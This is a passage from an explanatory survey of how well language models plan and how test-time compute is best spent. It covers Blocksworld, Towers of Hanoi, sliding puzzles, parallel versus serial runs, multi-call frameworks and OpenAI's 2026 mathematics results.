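In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) measured how close Gemini 3 Pro's plans came to the shortest possible. They treated Blocksworld as a version of path-star, the task that Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed. The table is the centre of the star and each tower of blocks is an arm. The prompt lists in scrambled order which block rests on which, so the model has to reconstruct a tower before it can tell what is covering the block it needs.

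In most of their tasks, no tower held more than one of the blocks needed for the goal, so the length of the shortest plan followed from a formula:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

Each block covering a goal block takes two actions to remove, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Every goal block except the lowest then takes two actions, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In one task, the goal was to put block b3 on block b16, with seven blocks covering b3 and three covering b16. The shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions, and Gemini 3 Pro found a plan of that length.

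The tasks became harder in four different ways:

| What increased | Tasks | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

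With at most one goal block per tower, most of Gemini 3 Pro's valid plans were as short as possible, including one with 766 actions. It could handle each tower separately and then stack the goal blocks. With two goal blocks in each tower, the goal required alternating between towers, and the share of tasks it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. It still solved about a third of the tasks, but its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it switched to a less efficient way of clearing towers. It appears to have had a good method for independent subproblems but did not reliably find the best plan when they interacted.

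The comparison with classical planners is weaker evidence. Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per task, but here LAMA had only 60 seconds. A second planner, which guarantees shortest plans, solved just one task within the same limit. On the interleaved tasks with eight and ten towers, LAMA found shortest plans, while Gemini 3 Pro's were 26 actions longer. LAMA's plans became much longer than Gemini's only from 12 towers on, and LAMA solved no tasks with more than 20 towers. A short program written for these towers could also clear and stack them without search.

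Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of a shortest plan, however long the plan was. In summaries of its reasoning, it listed the blocks above a goal block and then removed them in order. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model worked through the plan step by step. This is consistent with the earlier finding that networks can follow long arms of a path-star graph when they write the nodes down. The model also solved many of the problems when the researchers rewrote them as abstract operations on a graph, without mentioning blocks or stacking. One of these had a shortest plan of 989 actions.

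Extra conditions also make it harder for models to find a shortest plan. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions to planning problems, such as keeping a certain door locked throughout. In one example, the shortest plan grew from 4 actions to 14 when the agent had to avoid a green door and move a box to another room. OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one added condition, 30% with three and none with ten. GPT-5 also got worse as conditions were added. The conditions always lengthened the shortest plan, so the test doesn't separate the difficulty of obeying them from the difficulty of longer plans.

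Mantenoglou and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought and found lookahead and backtracking. But R1 usually looked for one valid plan and then tried to shorten it. To guarantee a shortest plan, a search has to rule out every shorter one, usually by keeping track of many partial plans at once.

### Puzzles that defeated reasoning models

Several 2025 studies seemed to show that reasoning models fail at much simpler tasks. In the best known, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder: the Towers of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a jumping game with checkers, and a river crossing. In the river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

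On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Towers of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. The models wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Towers of Hanoi or the checkers game did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not generalise their reasoning to harder problems.

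Lawsen (2025) objected that the tests measured something else, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the model Claude Opus. The river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. Solutions to the Towers of Hanoi can also exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens, since 13 discs would take some 82,000 at about ten tokens per move. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models almost always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure.

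The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and the Apple researchers later dropped those cases. They replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. They also dropped the Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 discs, but the token limit can't explain the failures with fewer discs. Eight discs need 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, and the first illegal move usually came around move 40. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. This might explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move early in the list.

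In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Towers of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves per call and started each call where the previous one ended. The model still struggled with about eight or more discs, so long output was not the only problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves that shifted discs back and forth.

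When the test included only solvable river crossings, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that difficulty depended less on the size of the puzzle than on how few solutions it had.

Like the million-step run described earlier, these Towers of Hanoi tests mostly measure how well a model carries out a plan. If a model fails even when the prompt gives it the method, lack of a plan can't explain the failure.

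Sliding puzzles are a better test of search because moving one tile into place often disturbs others. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) used the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid to put them in order. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of 50 puzzles with its best prompt and no tools, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than one. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when it was given up to three more attempts from the last valid position, with hints about its error and the length of the shortest solution. These solutions took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 21 moves.

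The researchers then had the models choose one move per call from a list of legal moves, and none solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every game. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning, but the test's design also contributed. Each call showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and a game ended as soon as any position recurred. The model couldn't see which older positions to avoid, and to continue a plan from an earlier call, it had to work the plan out again.

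Newer models have improved on these sliding-puzzle results. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, collected 8,400 plans for larger, four-by-four puzzles, again without tools or feedback. Some models completed every trial, each in a single response, but their plans became less efficient as the shortest solution got longer. The best models' remaining weakness on this test is therefore wasted moves, much as Bohnet and colleagues found in Blocksworld.

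### What the critics still have right

Language models can now solve some planning problems, contrary to the broad claim that they can't plan. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 of the 360 competition-style tasks, even though it writes one token at a time and cannot erase. Models can also produce long plans despite the risk of accumulating errors. GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. By the compounding formula, a model needs an error rate below about one in 2,500 steps to have an even chance of completing a plan that long.

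The critics' earlier findings describe models without reasoning training better than models with it. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks, and none of those with random names. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains most of its advantage. These scores don't measure how much a model plans within one forward pass, because the successful models could write thousands of tokens before answering.

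Unlike a sound and complete classical planner, a language model may still return an invalid plan without warning, or fail to recognise that a task has no solution. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27% as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54%. With random names, it recognised only 16% and wrongly called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. Newer models may be better at recognising unsolvable tasks, but a high score on solvable tasks doesn't show this. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a shortest plan using only a model's generated text.

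Classical planners also need far less time and computing power. On the 600 small Blocksworld problems, o1-preview averaged 40 seconds and about 42 cents per problem. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. The planners that Corrêa and colleagues tested ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

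These comparisons start from a PDDL description, which most people who need a plan don't have. A language model can work from an ordinary request. It can also translate the request into PDDL for a classical planner to solve, a combination that Valmeekam and colleagues expected to cost a fraction as much as o1. The planner's guarantees would apply only to the translated task, not to the original request.

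## Many calls against one long run at equal cost

A framework that makes many calls almost always uses more computation than a single answer does. If it also scores higher, it may be letting the model solve problems that were beyond it (extension) or bringing out answers the model would sometimes have given anyway (elicitation). The difference affects how useful the framework is, because there are often ways to elicit an answer with less computation, such as asking again.

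### Two tests

One way to test a framework is to give it and the model alone the same budget, in tokens or money. The other is to sample the model alone many times and check whether any attempt succeeds.

In the Game of 24 results from 2023, GPT-4 solved 74% of the games with Tree of Thoughts. When it wrote a hundred chains of thought per game, at least one was right for 49% of the games. For the price of one tree search, it could have written about 157 chains, which would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. So the search did more than give GPT-4 extra attempts, at least on this puzzle.

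The sampling test needs a fixed number of attempts, because softmax gives every token some probability and a model could in principle write any text with enough attempts. A model can also pass the test by lucky guessing. Answers on the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random a thousand times would have a 63% chance of guessing the right one at least once.

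Both problems came up in a 2025 dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models had higher coverage with tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good answers more likely without adding new abilities.

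A made-up case shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose the untrained model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained one always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 60% to 5% with one attempt per problem, but the untrained model leads by 99% to 60% with a hundred.

Wen and colleagues replied that some of the untrained models' right answers came from faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be right, as judged by a language model, the trained models stayed ahead. In ProRL, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems on which the original failed however often they sampled it. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more likely to give answers it could already reach, or let it solve new problems, depending on the task and the length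 of training. Multi-call frameworks could also be compared with many samples from the model alone, but most studies compare them with a single attempt.

### Serial and parallel spending

A program can spend a budget serially, on one long run in which each step can use all the earlier ones, or in parallel, on several runs that can't see one another. Here is a budget of 64,000 tokens spent both ways, for a model that writes 100 tokens a second:

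| | One run of 64,000 tokens | Eight runs of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible chain of steps | 64,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Waiting time | 10 min 40 s | 1 min 20 s |
| Pairs of tokens the attention layers compare | about 2 billion | about 0.26 billion |
| Copies of the prompt | 1 | 8 |

With the same number of tokens, the long run still takes more computation, because each new token has to attend to everything before it. The user also waits eight times as long.

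If a problem requires a 20,000-token calculation, none of the eight short runs can finish it. Suppose instead that the difficulty is finding the right idea, and that a short run succeeds 20% of the time, while the long run, which can drop a bad idea and try another, succeeds 70% of the time. If the short runs are independent, at least one of the eight is right 83% of the time, which looks better than 70%.

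The user still has to pick one answer from the parallel runs. With a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a program that returns one of the accepted answers at random is right only 63% of the time. In this comparison, parallel runs have higher coverage than the long run but lower accuracy. Studies that compare the coverage of many samples with the accuracy of one long chain are therefore biased towards sampling, unless a sound checker is available.

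The best-known early comparison is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, by Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar (2024). They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics problems and varied how it used a given amount of computation. The model did best on easy problems by revising one answer repeatedly, and on harder ones by mixing revisions with fresh attempts. Search guided by a trained evaluator also helped on harder problems, but on easy ones a larger search could lower accuracy because it found steps that the evaluator overrated.

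Choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty matched the performance of best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation. On problems that the small model sometimes solved, this approach could also let it beat a model about 14 times larger that used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra computation at answering time helped little, and using a larger model worked better. This suggests that the extra computation elicits ability the model already has, since it helped where the model had some success.

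The model in that study had no training in long reasoning, so the exact trade-offs are out of date. The advice to allocate computation according to each question's difficulty is still relevant. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that current reasoning models don't reliably do this on their own.

### Reasoning models with larger budgets

Few studies compare long chains, parallel samples and tree search on current reasoning models using equal compute. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) comes close by testing several reasoning strategies at a range of budgets. Accuracy rose with the budget, but the simpler strategies levelled off at a lower accuracy than more elaborate ones reached. A strategy called Summary did best overall. The experiments covered only a few models and sets of problems, so they don't establish a general ranking.

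How much a model gains from a longer run may depend on how it was trained. Developers usually cap the length of attempts during reinforcement learning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that a model trained under a fixed cap can become more accurate within it but lose the ability to benefit from more serial computation. Models with adjustable reasoning effort may avoid this because their instructions include the budget. For a model with this problem, extra compute may help only if it is used for parallel runs.

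*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small search within a single chain of thought. The program pauses at each paragraph break, where a reasoning model tends to write a word such as "wait", "so" or "alternatively" that sets the direction of the next step. It runs the network on each candidate word and scores the word by combining the estimated chance of success with an estimate of how much of the solution is complete. It then draws one word at random, favouring those with higher scores.

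On four tests, this raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter version of R1 by 3.5 points and shortened its answers by 22.6%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 4.0 points, and its answers were 22.3% shorter. Few multi-call frameworks save tokens while raising accuracy. Choosing the words at random made both models worse, so the variety alone didn't help.

The result looks partly like elicitation, because the network could already write the better chains and needed guidance only where they branched. Some of that guidance came from outside the network, since the scorer learned from a larger model. In a separate experiment, a larger model wrote just the first token of each step, 2.9% of the text, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%. The gains on the hardest material also rest on few problems. The seven-billion-parameter model's improvement from 45.0% to 52.5% on one mathematics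 contest amounts to three questions out of 40.

AI labs now sell products that use parallel computation. OpenAI says the Pro versions of its models use it, and Google says the same of its Deep Think mode. In an Epoch AI test reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.2 at its highest ordinary reasoning setting scored 17%.

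The gap is large, but this wasn't an equal-cost test. Epoch ran Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website because of technical problems, so the conditions may have differed in other ways. A fair comparison would give the ordinary model as many attempts as the price of Pro would buy, then have it choose among its own answers. If it then scored as well as Pro, Pro's advantage would be convenience.

### Budgets that hurt

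More computation can also lower accuracy. In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, ranging from ones with seven billion parameters to OpenAI's o1-mini, on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, both when they added chains to a majority vote and when they increased the depth of a tree search.

Li and colleagues propose that each prompt has a limit on how much reasoning a model can usefully do. In their theory, every step adds some random noise and multiplies the error already present. The reasoning fails when the total error exceeds a tolerance, which happens after about

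N* = (1 / 2λ) · ln(1 + Ψ(e²λ − 1) / σ²)

steps, where the exponent of e is 2λ. λ is the rate at which errors grow, σ² is the noise per step and Ψ is the tolerance. If errors grow by about 10% per step (λ = 0.1) and the tolerance is 100 times the noise, N* is about 16 steps. Cutting the noise to a tenth extends this only to 27.

Like the compounding formula, this one does not account for error correction. If a model corrects its errors faster than it makes new ones, λ is negative and there may be no limit. GPT-5's run of more than 2,000 additions in one turn is hard to reconcile with a short fixed horizon on easy steps, though harder steps could be different.

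Majority voting can also become less accurate with more votes even without a limit on reasoning. Suppose every question has one tempting wrong answer, and the model is right 70% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single answer is then right 58% of the time overall. A vote among 11 answers raises this to 65%, because accuracy on the first group rises faster than accuracy on the second falls. A vote among 101 lowers it to 61%, and with ever more votes it settles at 60%. Each chain is as accurate as before, but with more votes the majority is less often right by luck on questions the model usually gets wrong.

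Deeper trees may fail because of faulty evaluators instead, as Chen, White and colleagues' experiments would predict.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues built Halo, a program that measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. When attention is spread too widely, Halo has the model summarise its work, deletes the intermediate steps and restarts from the question and the summary. They report that Halo succeeded 76.4% of the time on RULER, a test with long inputs, which was about three times the rate of a rival method, and that it used a third of the tokens that Tree of Thoughts needed. Halo is itself a multi-call framework, so the finding that long runs go wrong is also a reason to use several shorter runs, each starting from a clean text.

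In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within single chains. Extra reasoning tokens helped less and less as budgets grew, and longer reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers. The best length depended on the problem's difficulty, and stopping at a moderate budget saved a lot of computation with about the same accuracy. The link between length and abandoned answers is a correlation, and hard problems could cause both. But it is still a reason to design programs that record earlier answers rather than rely only on the last one.

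### A framework that fades as models improve

Results on *PlanBench*, where GPT-4 did so badly, show how much a framework's value depends on the model it uses. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that starts from an ordinary description of a task. A coordinating model turns the description into structured notes and then into PDDL, and a classical planner searches for a plan.

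If something goes wrong, the coordinator reads the validator's error messages and picks a specialised agent to repair the PDDL, such as one for syntax errors. It can also write instructions for a new agent suited to the problem. The program runs at most four rounds of generation and repair. Finally, a model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

La Malfa and colleagues ran each model with and without the framework, on 50 problems per task, three times over. The last three rows come from Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of everyday scheduling:

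| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4, framework | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
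| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

On the four *PlanBench* tasks, the framework greatly improved GPT-5.4's results and raised the average of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash already averaged about 97% without the framework, which changed its average by only 0.1%.

Without the framework, GPT-5.4 averaged only 28%, far below GPT-5 mini. It may have run with little or no reasoning, a setting that OpenAI offers. If so, letting it think for longer might have closed much of the gap between its scores with and without the framework. An equal-cost test would compare the framework with that longer run.

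The gain also provides little evidence about GPT-5.4's own planning. The classical planner found the plans and GPT-5.4 had to describe the task correctly, so the combined system's advantage over GPT-5.4 alone comes from the planner. Each run also made only one attempt per problem, so the results don't show how often GPT-5.4 would have found a valid plan if sampled a hundred times.

The scheduling tasks show where a planner stops helping. La Malfa and colleagues describe these tasks as closer to constraint satisfaction, in which the solver must make choices that fit together, than to finding a sequence of actions. They also say the strongest models have little room left to improve on these tasks. This lack of room fits the calendar results but not the trip planning results, where GPT-5.4 failed on almost everything with or without the framework while Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly all of it.

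### Gains measured in training compute

A developer who wants a better system can also pay for a better model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put frameworks and training on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computation C and measure its score on a benchmark.
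2. Add the framework, or another improvement made after training, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach the new score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a framework makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and mostly derived minimum gains from published results. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

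| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of an answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | more than 20 | about the same |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| LATS, on short programs | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| Best of 100 answers, chosen by a trained checker | more than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Tree of Thoughts | not enough data | 100 times |

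By these estimates, LATS improved performance about as much as chain-of-thought prompting, at eight times the running cost. The tests differ, so the ranking is rough, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark is also narrower than the gain from more training, which tends to improve a model at everything.

Whether a high running cost is worth paying depends on how many answers are needed. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Suppose a basic answer from such a model costs one cent. Training with ten times the computation would add $450 million, while a framework that makes each answer 80 times as expensive would add 79 cents per answer. The framework is cheaper up to about 570 million answers, ignoring the larger model's higher running cost. It would therefore save money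 for a laboratory working on a few hundred research problems, but a company answering a billion everyday questions would spend less by training the larger model.

Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers and others can therefore improve a released model without retraining it. Safety tests at release measure the model with the methods known at the time. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by introducing protections before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous.

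The *PlanBench* results suggest that such gains may not last across generations of models. One framework helped GPT-5.4 a great deal but did not help Gemini 3 Flash on the same tasks. Davidson and colleagues also point to the opposite tendency, where some methods start working only when a model is large enough.

### One prompt, 372 problems

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Its earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took a swarm of 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computation, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds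 More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

This looks like strong evidence for one long run. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts that time very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

That price leaves out the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost $1,100 to $11,000, and all the attempts together cost $400,000 to $4 million. The upper total is comparable to the cost of the swarm, but it covers hundreds of problems instead of one.

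Readers also can't tell from a single prompt what system produced the answer. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, with summaries of the model's reasoning. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objected that outsiders can't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or in a loop with the proof checker Lean. Google's Cogentic can also start from one prompt, but it runs a team of agents.

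Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the published prompt for an earlier OpenAI proof. It told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 parallel agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. By contrast, OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture seems to have relied on one model reasoning at length. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who describes a model tuned to think out loud about a problem more or less endlessly.

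The estimates for the October results are compatible with either one long run or many parallel runs. One million tokens in three hours is about 93 a second, a plausible speed for a single run. Twenty million in the same time would be about 1,850 a second, which would almost certainly require many runs at once. ChatGPT Pro also uses parallel computation, so OpenAI's unit of measurement may cover several chains of thought.

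These averages exclude the most striking result, a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more than three hours.
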